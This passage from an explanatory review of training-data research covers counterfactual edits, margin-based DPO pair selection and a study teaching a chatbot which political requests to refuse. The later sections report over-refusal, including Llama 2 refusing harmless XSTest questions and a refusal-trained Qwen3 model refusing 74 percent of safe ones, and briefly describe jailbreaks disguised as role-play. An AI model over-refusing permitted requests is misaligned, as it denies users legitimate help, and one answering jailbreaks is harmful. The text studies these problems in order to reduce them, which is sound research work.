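But the edits also have a benefit. Suppose a third feature, such as genre, equals $y$ plus noise in the training data but is pure noise in the texts the model classifies later. Without edits, the model uses all three features and classifies 76 percent of the later texts correctly. With edits to $A$ alone, it ignores both genre and $B$ and gets 73 percent right. With edits to both $A$ and $B$, it ignores only genre and gets 84 percent right.

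Joshi and He prove that in this model, incomplete edits do worse than no edits when the edited features carry too little of the relevant signal. (They put the limit at about 77 percent of the signal, measured by squared strength, but working it out from their definitions gives 50 percent. In the example, $A$ carries 36 percent.)

They then tested the idea on Kaushik and colleagues' language-inference edits, which they sorted by type. Each RoBERTa model trained on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, while a comparison model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns give accuracy in percent on different types of edit:

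| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Models trained on either replaced words or inserted words did better than the comparison model on the type of edit they were trained on and worse on the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category that overlaps with the others, reduced performance on other types less.

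A second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fits the theory less well. Training on word replacements in this dataset improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the ordinary examples may have kept the model using the other features.

Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose when they included more types of edit in the language-inference dataset while keeping it at 1,400 examples. Collecting more edits from the same kind of workers was less useful. Edited data outperformed ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, probably because the workers kept making the same few changes. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. Edited data was about half a point better than ordinary data with BERT, but almost four points worse with RoBERTa.

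Repetitive editing also helps explain the harm on the negation test. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and contradictions made up a larger share of the sentences with negation words in the edited data than in the originals. This strengthened the shortcut of treating negation words as a sign of contradiction, which the edits were supposed to remove.

### More varied edits

Two projects in 2022 tried to get more varied edits by generating them automatically. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) searched a large collection of text for passages that might suggest a way to change the label, then gave words from them to GPT-3, which wrote the edit. Asked to contradict "My taxes are $135", GPT-3 wrote that they are not $135 when it had no retrieved words, but that they are probably over $135 when it had them.

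The variety of the edits made a difference on HANS, a test that detects when a model assumes one sentence follows from another just because they share most of their words. A model trained on MNLI alone scored 68.2 percent. Adding GPT-3's unaided edits lowered the score to 64.4 percent, while adding the more varied edits raised it to 72.6 percent. On short film reviews from another dataset, the varied edits raised accuracy from 84.6 to 90.8 percent, compared with 88.2 percent for edits by people.

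About 40 percent of the varied edits had the wrong label. These errors matter less here than in a minimal teaching set, because the edits were a small addition to a large dataset. For the film reviews, the mislabelled edits made up less than 3 percent of the training examples.

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) did not keep edits minimal. They kept the main things a review mentioned, such as "plot devices", and had a language model tuned to the opposite sentiment write a new sentence around them. With equal numbers of generated examples, classifiers trained with these looser rewrites scored about 92 percent on Amazon product reviews. That was better than with minimal edits from two automatic methods and about the same as with edits by people. The gain was small, since a classifier trained without any such examples scored 90.4 percent.

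Dropping the requirement to mention the same things worsened the results on nearly every test. Howard and colleagues conclude that the best rewrites are less similar to the original than a minimal edit but more similar than an unrelated example with the opposite label. But in a hand check of 50 of their closer rewrites, only about half had changed the sentiment, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

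### Edits written by newer language models

The models in these experiments are far weaker than today's. Newer language models can write edits more cheaply than crowd workers, but they still make mistakes. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports that single-attempt methods often fail to change the label reliably. The paper's method gives the language model feedback, such as how confident the classifier is, and lets it try again. Training on the resulting edits substantially improved classifiers' accuracy and robustness.

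A valid edit may also have to leave some judgements unchanged. In "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull", an edit that reverses the opinion of the battery should not affect the opinion of the screen. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, generated such edits and rejected any that failed to reverse the intended opinion or that changed another one. They also used the edits to test classifiers. The best classifier was right on 87.2 percent of ordinary examples but responded correctly to only 72.1 percent of the reversed opinions.

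Training on the edited examples raised accuracy on ordinary examples only from 87.2 to 88.4 percent, but raised accuracy on edited pairs from 62.8 to 74.6 percent. Swapping in words of opposite meaning raised accuracy on edited pairs to just 64.1 percent, so the quality of the edits mattered. Rafiuddin and colleagues did not compare their edits with an equal number of extra ordinary reviews. In language inference, that comparison had removed the apparent advantage of edited examples.

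In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) studied *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The task was to answer questions from a passage, with only a few training examples. They measured how close an example was to the boundary by its margin, here the gap between the teacher's first and second choices of answer. Training on examples with small margins made the student worse.

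Pairing each such example with an edited passage that changes the answer improved the student. If the passage says a bridge opened in 1932, the edit might change the year to 1954. With 32 pairs, this raised the share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA, a standard set of questions, by an average of 8.8 points over ordinary distillation with the same budget. The edited copy shows which detail decides the answer, which a borderline example doesn't show on its own.

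Kehelella and Dutta also prove a bound on how far the student's boundary can be from the teacher's. Suppose that the two models agree on both members of every pair, and that the members of a pair are at most $\alpha$ apart. Both boundaries must then pass between them, as with the requests at 69 and 70. If every point on either boundary is also within $\varepsilon$ of a place where some pair straddles it, then

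$$\text{largest distance between the boundaries} \le \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

Smaller edits reduce $\alpha$, but only wider coverage reduces $\varepsilon$. If every edit changes the verb, $\alpha$ can be tiny while the part of the boundary that depends on the number is far from every pair. The proof assumes good coverage, which a developer has no direct way to check. Kehelella and Dutta's edits all replace the answer with another of the same type, such as one date with another, so a student can learn from them to read the passage, but they help less with small changes in the question. Their students, from the T5 and Qwen2.5 families, are also much weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may already have learned from ordinary text much of what they could learn from such pairs.

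## Choosing close or clearly separated pairs of responses

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same request, rather than two versions of the request. AI models can now judge the responses cheaply, so a developer often has more pairs than she wants to train on. She can keep the pairs whose responses are almost equally good, or the pairs in which one is clearly better. Studies in 2025 reached opposite conclusions about which to keep, in some cases using the same dataset.

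### What one judgement shows

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of $m$ gives the better response a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$ of winning. To see how much one judgement reveals about $m$, let $y$ be 1 if the better response wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the judgement is

$$y \log p + (1 - y) \log (1 - p),$$

and its slope with respect to $m$ is $y - p$. If this slope is usually steep, a small change in $m$ makes the observed judgements much more or less likely, so they pin $m$ down well. Statisticians call the average squared slope the *Fisher information*. Here it is

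$$I(m) = p(1 - p).$$

| Margin | Better response loses | Information | Judgements needed to estimate the margin to ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 5,700 |

The last column uses one standard error. At a margin of 4, the judge nearly always picks the same response, so one more judgement adds little. A judgement is informative only if it could have gone either way, so close pairs look best by this measure, but their labels are also the least reliable for the same reason. The gridworld comparisons avoided this problem by assuming a judge who never makes mistakes.

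Random errors average out over many judgements, but a judge's consistent errors don't. Suppose an AI judge adds 0.5 to the score of whichever response is longer. If the shorter response is better by 0.3, the bias puts the longer one ahead by 0.2, and most labels will be wrong however many the developer collects. If the shorter response is better by 2, it stays ahead by 1.5, and 82 percent of the labels will be right.

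The calculation also measures information about one pair's margin, and a developer wants to know what makes responses good in general. Two identical responses have a margin of 0, the best value in the table, and teach nothing. Suppose the score is a weight $w$ times some feature, and the two responses differ by $z$ on that feature. The information about $w$ is then

$$z^2\,p(1 - p).$$

If $w$ is 1, this is 0 at a margin of 0, about 0.42 at a margin of 2 and 0.28 at a margin of 4. It peaks at a margin of 2.4, where the better response wins 92 percent of the time. Close pairs are therefore best only if the responses still differ substantially, for example when one is more accurate and the other is clearer.

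Lin et al. (*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*) also start from the Bradley–Terry formula but calculate how far the loss measured on a dataset strays from its expected value. Large, consistent preference differences reduce this error. The formula alone doesn't determine which pairs are better, because that depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

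### Direct preference optimisation

The conflicting studies mostly train models with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model, and gives a response $y$ to a request $x$ the *implicit reward*

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

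where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the implicit margin is $\Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$, and the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

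This is the Bradley–Terry formula with implicit rewards as the scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by about 22,000. Factors this large are common because the probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

Each training step moves the model's weights $\theta$ against the gradient

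$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. A pair that the model already separates well therefore hardly changes the model, while a close pair still does. At a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair opposite to its label, the factor is 0.88, so mislabelled pairs can have the largest effect on the model.

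This argument for close pairs has two gaps. First, the model and the reference model are identical when training starts, so every pair has a margin of 0 and the same factor of 0.5. Second, the other factor, $\partial \Delta / \partial \theta$, is close to zero when the two responses are nearly the same, because almost any change to the weights affects both equally.

### Studies with opposite results

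Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, favour close pairs. They computed implicit margins with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, kept the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, and trained a different model on them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, favour easy pairs. They trained models on one half of a dataset, measured the DPO loss on the other half, and dropped the pairs with the highest loss.

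*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairs with the largest combined margins from two scorers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds new pairs by generating many responses to each request and choosing two of them by score.

All four used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 requests, and tested models on AlpacaEval 2. In this test, a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for the length of the answers:

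| Study | Model trained | Pairs used | Win rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | Smallest 10% of margins | 18.4 | Random 10%: 17.5; all pairs: 18.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Easiest 50% | 24.9 | All pairs: 18.2 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Largest 10% of combined margins | 19.5 | Random 10%: 12.3; all pairs: 17.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Well-separated pairs | 48.2 | Close pairs: 34.6 |

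The starting models and training settings differ, so only the figures within a row are comparable. The gain from close pairs was the smallest of the four. On the three other datasets Qi and colleagues tried, close pairs also beat random selection by only about one point.

Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues disagree more directly than their descriptions suggest. The DPO loss rises as the implicit margin falls, so ranking pairs by loss or by margin gives the same order for any one scoring model, and one method keeps the end of that ranking that the other discards. Qi and colleagues report beating a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they describe it as selecting by margin and a reward model's uncertainty, which is a different rule, and they limited it to 10 percent of the data.

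"Smallest margin" can also mean either the margin closest to zero or the most negative one. Qi and colleagues rank margins by signed value, so −3 comes before 0. If the scoring model gives the rejected response the higher score in at least a tenth of the pairs, every selected pair has a negative margin. They exclude such pairs from their gradient argument as undesirable, so their experiment may not have tested the nearly equal pairs that the argument is about.

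Deng and colleagues tested the two kinds separately. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs at a time, using either implicit margins or those of an external scorer, a separate model trained to rate responses. These are the win rates, in percent:

| Dataset and scorer | Most positive | Near zero | Most negative | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, external | 66.3 | 42.0 | 22.0 | 46.5 |
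| Summaries, implicit | 30.8 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 46.5 |
| Dialogue, external | 82.3 | 76.5 | 69.8 | 84.3 |
| Dialogue, implicit | 92.3 | 81.3 | 32.0 | 84.3 |
| UltraFeedback, external | 91.2 | 73.3 | 25.8 | 82.9 |
| UltraFeedback, implicit | 89.8 | 77.1 | 37.0 | 82.9 |

Pairs near zero did worse than random pairs in every row, and the most negative pairs did worst. But the most positive pairs beat random pairs in only four of the six rows, and for summaries scored by implicit margin, they did worse than pairs near zero.

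Xiao and colleagues show that the gap can also be too wide. In one experiment they generated 400 responses to each request, always used the best one as the preferred response, and varied the rejected one. The positions are in standard deviations from the average score:

| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 above average | 28.4 |
| 1 above average | 42.3 |
| Average | 48.2 |
| 1 below average | 48.3 |
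| 2 below average | 49.1 |
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 |

Pairing the best response with one that scores anywhere from average to two standard deviations below average works about equally well. Pairing it with the worst response gave the lowest training loss but a poorer model. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the worst of 400 responses is a statistical outlier. If that response is garbled, for instance, a model can learn to avoid it without learning much about quality.

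### Who scores the margin

Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the external and implicit margins they measured. A pair with a large implicit margin could have any external margin, including a strongly negative one. Huang, Wu and colleagues likewise report in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that the two margins often contradict each other on the same data. Gao and colleagues found that neither an external scorer's margin nor GPT-4's ratings reliably predicted which pairs would be hard for a model. Two studies of "close" pairs will therefore cover partly different pairs if they use different scorers.

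Deng and colleagues also tested a third scorer, based on how predictable each response is given the request, and it reversed the usual result. On the dialogue data, its near-zero pairs gave a win rate of 90 percent, compared with 11 percent for its most positive pairs.

Their remedy is to require agreement. They convert each scorer's margin into a probability $p_i$ that the label is correct, and combine the probabilities as

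$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1 - p_i)}.$$

The formula combines scores of 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.90, but scores of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5, so the second pair ranks lower. Training on the pairs selected this way gave win rates of 83, 90 and 92 percent on the three datasets, compared with 37, 92 and 81 percent for training on the full datasets. The formula assumes that the scorers make independent errors, so two scorers that both favour long answers would still pass the same bad pairs.

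Different implicit scorers agree much better with one another. Qi and colleagues tried three families of scoring model and got similar results from each. All three had already been preference-trained on other data, whereas Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues trained their implicit scorers on part of the dataset they were filtering. A scorer trained on part of the dataset learns its usual pattern, so a low margin marks an exception to that pattern. For a scorer trained on other data, a low margin may instead mark something new that the dataset could add. This difference could explain why the same rule gave opposite results, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of scorer directly.

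### Label noise and the size of the model

Deng and colleagues attribute the advantage of large margins to label noise. Close pairs have more wrong labels, which partly cancel the correct ones, so the model learns weaker preferences than it should.

Noise can't fully explain why pairs with larger margins train better models. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues removed noise by assuming access to a perfect scorer, and larger-margin pairs still did better. Training on the easiest 20 percent of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. Larger-margin pairs also kept their advantage when the scores were made noisy.

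Gao and colleagues tested for noise by reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs, which did not help. This shows that those labels were not mostly wrong. They could still have been unreliable, because if half were wrong, reversing them all would leave half wrong.

Their explanation is that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes and got the best results with the easiest 64 percent of pairs for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71 percent for 7 billion and 81 percent for 14 billion. Wibisono and colleagues also found that easy pairs helped smaller models most. This fits the earlier finding that a teacher should avoid examples the learner tends to misread.

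In one exception, Qi and colleagues also used their smallest-margin pairs to train a scorer with only 2 billion parameters, and it beat scorers trained on random pairs from all four datasets.

### Settings that change the answer

How much better close pairs look than well-separated ones can depend on the constant $\beta$, so a comparison at a single value may mislead. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that trained on both kinds of pairs with different values of $\beta$. At 0.1, the win rate was 43 percent with close pairs and 7 percent with well-separated ones. At 0.5, the figures were 33 and 31 percent.

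A low $\beta$ also lets the model move far from its starting point. When Deng and colleagues trained models on 6,000 large-margin pairs with $\beta$ at 0.01, the models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely.

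Fan and colleagues propose a training method whose threshold depends on the dataset. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses (a token is a word or part of a word). The method measures how far apart they are by the ratio

$$\frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. Training pushes this ratio up until it reaches a threshold $\xi$, and then almost ignores the pair. If $a_w$ is −0.6 and $a_l$ is −1.0, the ratio is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.35, the model keeps learning from this pair until the ratio has risen by another 0.1.

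To set $\xi$, they compute the ratio for every pair before training starts. They put the threshold at the 95th percentile for datasets built by a strong scorer, where the pairs tend to be close, and at the 99.9th percentile for datasets built by a weaker scorer, where the pairs tend to be far apart. For their four datasets, this gave thresholds of 0.28 and 0.35 for close pairs, and 0.45 and 0.9 for well-separated ones.

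On one dataset of close pairs, the method reached a win rate of 57.5 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for DPO. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile reduced the win rate by only about a point. Under any of these settings, training starts with at least 90 percent of the pairs and drops each one only once the model separates it well enough. The method therefore doesn't require choosing between close and well-separated pairs in advance.

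### Choosing comparisons as a set

All these rules give each pair a score of its own. *Optimal design*, a branch of statistics, asks instead which set of observations would determine the unknown quantities best. If a response's score is a weighted sum of features, and the responses in pair $i$ differ by the list of amounts $z_i$, the information in the whole set is the matrix

$$M = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

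A common criterion, D-optimality, chooses the set that maximizes the determinant of $M$, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about all the weights. Suppose the features are accuracy and politeness, and each pair contributes an amount $c$ of information about the one feature on which its responses differ. Ten pairs that differ only in accuracy give a determinant of $10c \times 0 = 0$, because they provide no information about politeness. Five pairs of each kind give $5c \times 5c = 25c^2$. A margin filter can't distinguish these two sets because it uses only $p_i$.

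Nian, Yang and colleagues make the same objection in *DOG-DPO* to methods that select safety data one pair at a time. They argue that reducing each pair to a single number discards the direction in which its responses differ.

Optimal design can also say where to put comparisons around a boundary. Suppose that, for the chatbot with risk scores from 1 to 100, answering a request with score $s$ beats refusing it by a margin of

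$$0.1 \times (69.5 - s).$$

At a score of 69, an answer is better than a refusal by 0.05, and at 70 a refusal is better by 0.05. If the developer knows how fast this margin changes with the score, comparisons between an answer and a refusal work best right at the boundary. There, 400 judgements locate the boundary to within about one point, whereas two examples were enough without noise. At scores around 50 and 90, where the margin is 2, the same precision takes 950 judgements.

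If the developer doesn't know how fast the margin changes, the D-optimal design puts half of the comparisons on each side of the boundary, at margins of about 1.5. These margins correspond to scores of about 54 and 85, where the better response wins 82 percent of the time. The best pairs are then moderately separated, rather than as close or as far apart as possible. The design's weakness is that she must know roughly where the boundary is before choosing comparisons, so in practice she would start with a guess and adjust it after each round of judgements.

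### Average quality and the position of a boundary

Two responses can have similar scores without being near a behavioural boundary. The margin is near 0 between two equally good recipes for lentil soup, and also between answering a borderline chemistry question and refusing it. Only the second pair is relevant to where the chatbot should start refusing. The studies with results for or against close pairs mostly trained on general requests, where pairs like the recipes are likely to be common.

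Their tests have the same limitation. If eight of the 805 AlpacaEval questions were borderline requests, a model that got all eight wrong would lose at most one percentage point in win rate, about as much as Qi and colleagues gained over random selection. A chatbot that starts refusing at 60 and one that starts at 80 could have the same win rate, although one refuses too much and the other too little.

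Choosing pairs by margin can improve some skills and worsen others, which an average score can hide. When Qi and colleagues trained a scorer on only the small-margin pairs from one dataset instead of all the pairs, its accuracy rose from 69 to 78 percent on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 84 to 61 percent on reasoning. Gao and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained on easy pairs. Their Mistral model won many more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but it scored only 14 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30 percent after ordinary DPO. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but many of the hard pairs they had removed involved mathematics. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 brought the score back to 29 percent.

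Refusals could disappear from a dataset in the same way. In the chatbot example, if a developer keeps only pairs with a margin of 2 or more, no comparisons remain between scores of 50 and 89, and every threshold from 50 to 90 fits the remaining data. A filter based on held-out loss could also remove the pairs that correctly favor a refusal. If nearly all the pairs favor an answer, a scorer trained on half of them may learn to always score answers higher. The few pairs that correctly favor a refusal would then have the highest loss, so the filter would remove them first.

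## Teaching a chatbot which political requests to refuse

To find out where a chatbot starts refusing, researchers have to test it on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them. Several groups have done this since 2023, and some have also trained models on examples of both kinds.

### How researchers came to measure over-refusal

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these safety examples made the models much safer. With 2,000, the main model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

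The 50 questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full test has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones, which the researchers made by slightly changing the safe ones. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process becomes unsafe if "a Python process" is changed to "a person".

Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused 38 percent of the safe questions outright and another 22 percent in part. It objected to a question about where to buy a can of coke. An unmoderated model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions but fully answered 64 percent of the unsafe ones, so a score on only the safe or only the unsafe questions would be misleading.

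Röttger and colleagues think models like Llama 2 react to words such as "kill" instead of to the whole question. They suggest training on contrasting examples as one remedy.

### A boundary inside one topic

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering other political questions. Before training, the model refused only 9.47 percent of the harmful requests in their main test.

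A language model generated the harmful training requests in stages. It divided politics into subtopics and listed several things a person might want from each one. It then wrote requests in the voices of 38 personas, 10 moderate and the rest radical. The program also set a target length for each request, because uncontrolled generation produces too many short ones. This process produced about 40,000 requests.

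### Losing the hardest examples

Each request also needed a refusal for the model to learn from. López-Ávila and colleagues followed the method of *ThinkSafe* (2026), in which the model writes its own refusals. They instructed the model to refuse, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, checked that each response was a refusal. This keeps the training text close to the model's usual way of writing, but it relies on the model already being able to refuse.

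With one attempt per request, 8,009 of 40,293 requests (19.88 percent) produced no accepted refusal and were dropped from the training set. The model had answered these requests even when instructed to refuse, so they may have been the ones where it most needed training. If they lie near the boundary, dropping them leaves the boundary's position undetermined, as filtering preference pairs by margin can.

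Up to four rounds of retrying with stronger instructions left only 79 requests without a refusal. An easier fix was to reuse a general-purpose refusal from another request. This can't work for harmless requests, because a useful answer depends on the question.

In one of the closer comparisons López-Ávila and colleagues made between repaired and unrepaired data, the model refused 83 percent of harmful political requests after training with borrowed refusals and 75 percent after training without them. The two training sets also differed in other ways, including slightly different harmless examples. The researchers do not claim that one repair produces a better model than another.

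Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured difficulty directly by drawing 64 responses from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 *jailbreaks*, harmful requests disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. The model gave at least one safe response to all but five of them. The researchers then trained the model on either the hardest half of the jailbreaks that sometimes worked or a random half, mixed in both cases with harmless requests in the same style.

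Jailbreaks succeeded 5.1 percent of the time after training on the hardest half, compared with 7.9 percent after training on the random half. But the model trained on the hardest half also refused 49 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 30 percent for the other model. Putting hard refusals back into a training set may therefore increase over-refusal.

### Pairs that share a subject

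To make the boundary examples, López-Ávila and colleagues had a language model turn each harmful request into two requests about the same event or institution, one to refuse and one to answer. In one pair, the harmless request is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one is an instruction to argue that the force's conduct was malicious and deserves condemnation.

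The requests in these pairs differ more than the minimal edits used with text classifiers, so a model could learn a rule other than the intended one. In both pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless request is a question beginning with "What" and the harmful one is an instruction, so the rule "answer questions and refuse instructions" also fits. The form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions still complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions.

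A developer could rule out this shortcut by adding a harmless instruction, such as a request for a neutral summary of the policy, and a harmful question, such as how to frighten voters about refugees.

The harmless question in the other printed pair is about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. A model that invented an answer would pass, because the test checks only whether the model refused.

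### Different losses for the two sides

The model originally answered most of the harmful political requests, so training had to teach it to refuse them. For these examples, López-Ávila and colleagues used the ordinary loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which falls as the refusal $y$ becomes more likely.

On harmless requests the model already behaved well, and the aim was to prevent change. At each point in a response, the loss compares the probabilities that the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the model in training $\pi$ give to every possible next token $v$:

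$$\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi(v)}.$$

This quantity, the *forward KL divergence*, is zero when the two models agree. Suppose a response can begin only with a refusal or an answer, and the original model refuses 2 percent of the time. The loss is about 0.01 if training raises that rate to 5 percent, and about 0.42 if training raises it to 40 percent. Harmless examples therefore have no effect at the start of training, and they counteract refusals more strongly as refusals become more common.

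The method also preserves the original model's mistakes. This mattered little here because Qwen3-8B refused only 2 percent of the safe XSTest questions before training. But the method would be a poor way to fix a model like Llama 2, which already refused too much.

### What refusals alone taught

López-Ávila and colleagues first trained the model on harmful requests only, using retries to fill in missing refusals. After four passes through the data, it refused 84.75 percent of harmful political requests, up from 9.47 percent. It also refused 185 of the 250 safe XSTest questions (74 percent), up from 5 (2 percent).

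Like the developer who shows only requests with risk scores of 70 and above, López-Ávila and colleagues had given the model no example of where to stop refusing. The model did not refuse everything, but it refused requests well beyond politics.

The same spread made the model look safer. On three broader tests of harmful requests, its average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.26 to 0.14 percent, but a model that refused everything would score even better. When López-Ávila and colleagues added general harmless examples and boundary examples and trained for twelve passes, XSTest refusals fell to 9 percent, but the unsafe rate rose back to 19 percent.

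### Adding the other side of the boundary

A separate comparison tested the harmless halves of the pairs. It used refusals from single attempts and, apparently, 5,000 general harmless requests in both versions. One version also had 4,986 harmless boundary examples. The test had 1,539 new requests on each side:

| Error | Without boundary examples | With boundary examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
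| Harmless request refused | 507 (32.94%) | 64 (4.16%) | 443 fewer |
| Harmful request answered | 125 (8.12%) | 189 (12.28%) | 64 more |

Correct refusals fell from 91.88 to 87.72 percent. López-Ávila and colleagues give no confidence intervals and ran most experiments with a single random seed, but they repeated three training recipes with a second seed. Results differed between seeds by at most 6.5 percentage points for false refusals and 3.1 for correct refusals. The 28.8-point fall in false refusals is far larger than the difference between seeds, but the 4.2-point fall in correct refusals is only a little larger, so its exact size is uncertain.

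In a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, boundary examples also cut false refusals from 82 to 29 percent and correct refusals from 85 to 81 percent. The gain was similar to the first model's, but the second model still refused far too many harmless requests.

Adding examples also made the training set larger, but this is unlikely to explain any of the gain. In another set of runs, boundary examples without the general ones worked almost as well as both together, while a model trained on about the same number of general examples and no boundary examples still refused 53 percent of the harmless requests. The kind of example mattered here, unlike in the language-inference experiments.

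### When the exchange is worthwhile

Whether 443 fewer false refusals justify 64 more harmful answers depends on how bad each error is and how often each kind of request arrives. Let $h$ be the share of boundary requests that are harmful, and let one harmful answer cost as much as $c$ false refusals. Adding the boundary examples reduces the total cost if

$$(1-h) \times 0.2878 > h \times c \times 0.0416,$$

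which means that $c$ must be below about $6.9\,(1-h)/h$.

| Harmful share of boundary requests | Boundary examples pay off if one harmful answer costs less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 685 false refusals |
| 10% | 62 false refusals |
| 50%, as in the test | 6.9 false refusals |
| 90% | 0.8 false refusals |

For a civics tutor whose users are mostly students, the exchange looks good. For a service that propagandists target, it may not be.

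The calculation also has to account for users who reword a refused request and try again. If each rewording had an independent chance of success, someone who tried five times would get at least one harmful answer 35 percent of the time without the boundary examples and 48 percent of the time with them. Real attempts aren't independent, but neither version of the chatbot would stop a determined user.

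Röttger and colleagues argue that some over-refusal can be acceptable in exchange for much safer behaviour. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that excessive refusal in politics can restrict legitimate civic and educational use.

### What the pairs left undecided

The boundary examples had little effect outside politics. When López-Ávila and colleagues added a version of them whose answers WildGuard had checked, false refusals on the political pairs fell from 53 to 5 percent. Refusals on XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, stayed at 13 percent.

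Other harmless examples reduced XSTest refusals. In one experiment, replacing general answers from an outside source with the model's own checked answers cut refusals from 15.2 to 5.2 percent after four passes. The experiment changed the source and added the check at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

They also built 11,955 harmless requests that sound dangerous, in 18 categories. Training on them also reduced refusals on XSTest, but ten of the categories match XSTest's own ten, so XSTest is not an independent test of how well the examples work. The effect on harmful requests is unclear because the main text describes a fall in unsafe responses relative to refusal-only training, while a figure caption describes a rise from near zero.

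The correct answers are open to dispute. The target mix for the program that wrote the pairs was 40 percent clear violations, 40 percent borderline ones and a mixture in the rest. In the published example, a request for a speech condemning a border agency counts as harmful, but a debating student might reasonably make the same request. A score of 88 percent therefore measures agreement with how the program classified manipulation. López-Ávila and colleagues say the boundary is a choice for whoever deploys the model.

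The test requests came from an earlier version of the same generator and passed through the same pair-writing step. Nobody has fully checked them for near-copies of the training requests. WildGuard also both filtered the training refusals and scored the test. If its output was unreadable during testing, the software counted the response as an answer. A similar concern arose in work on text classifiers, where the same workers wrote the training and test edits.

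### The same exchange in other experiments

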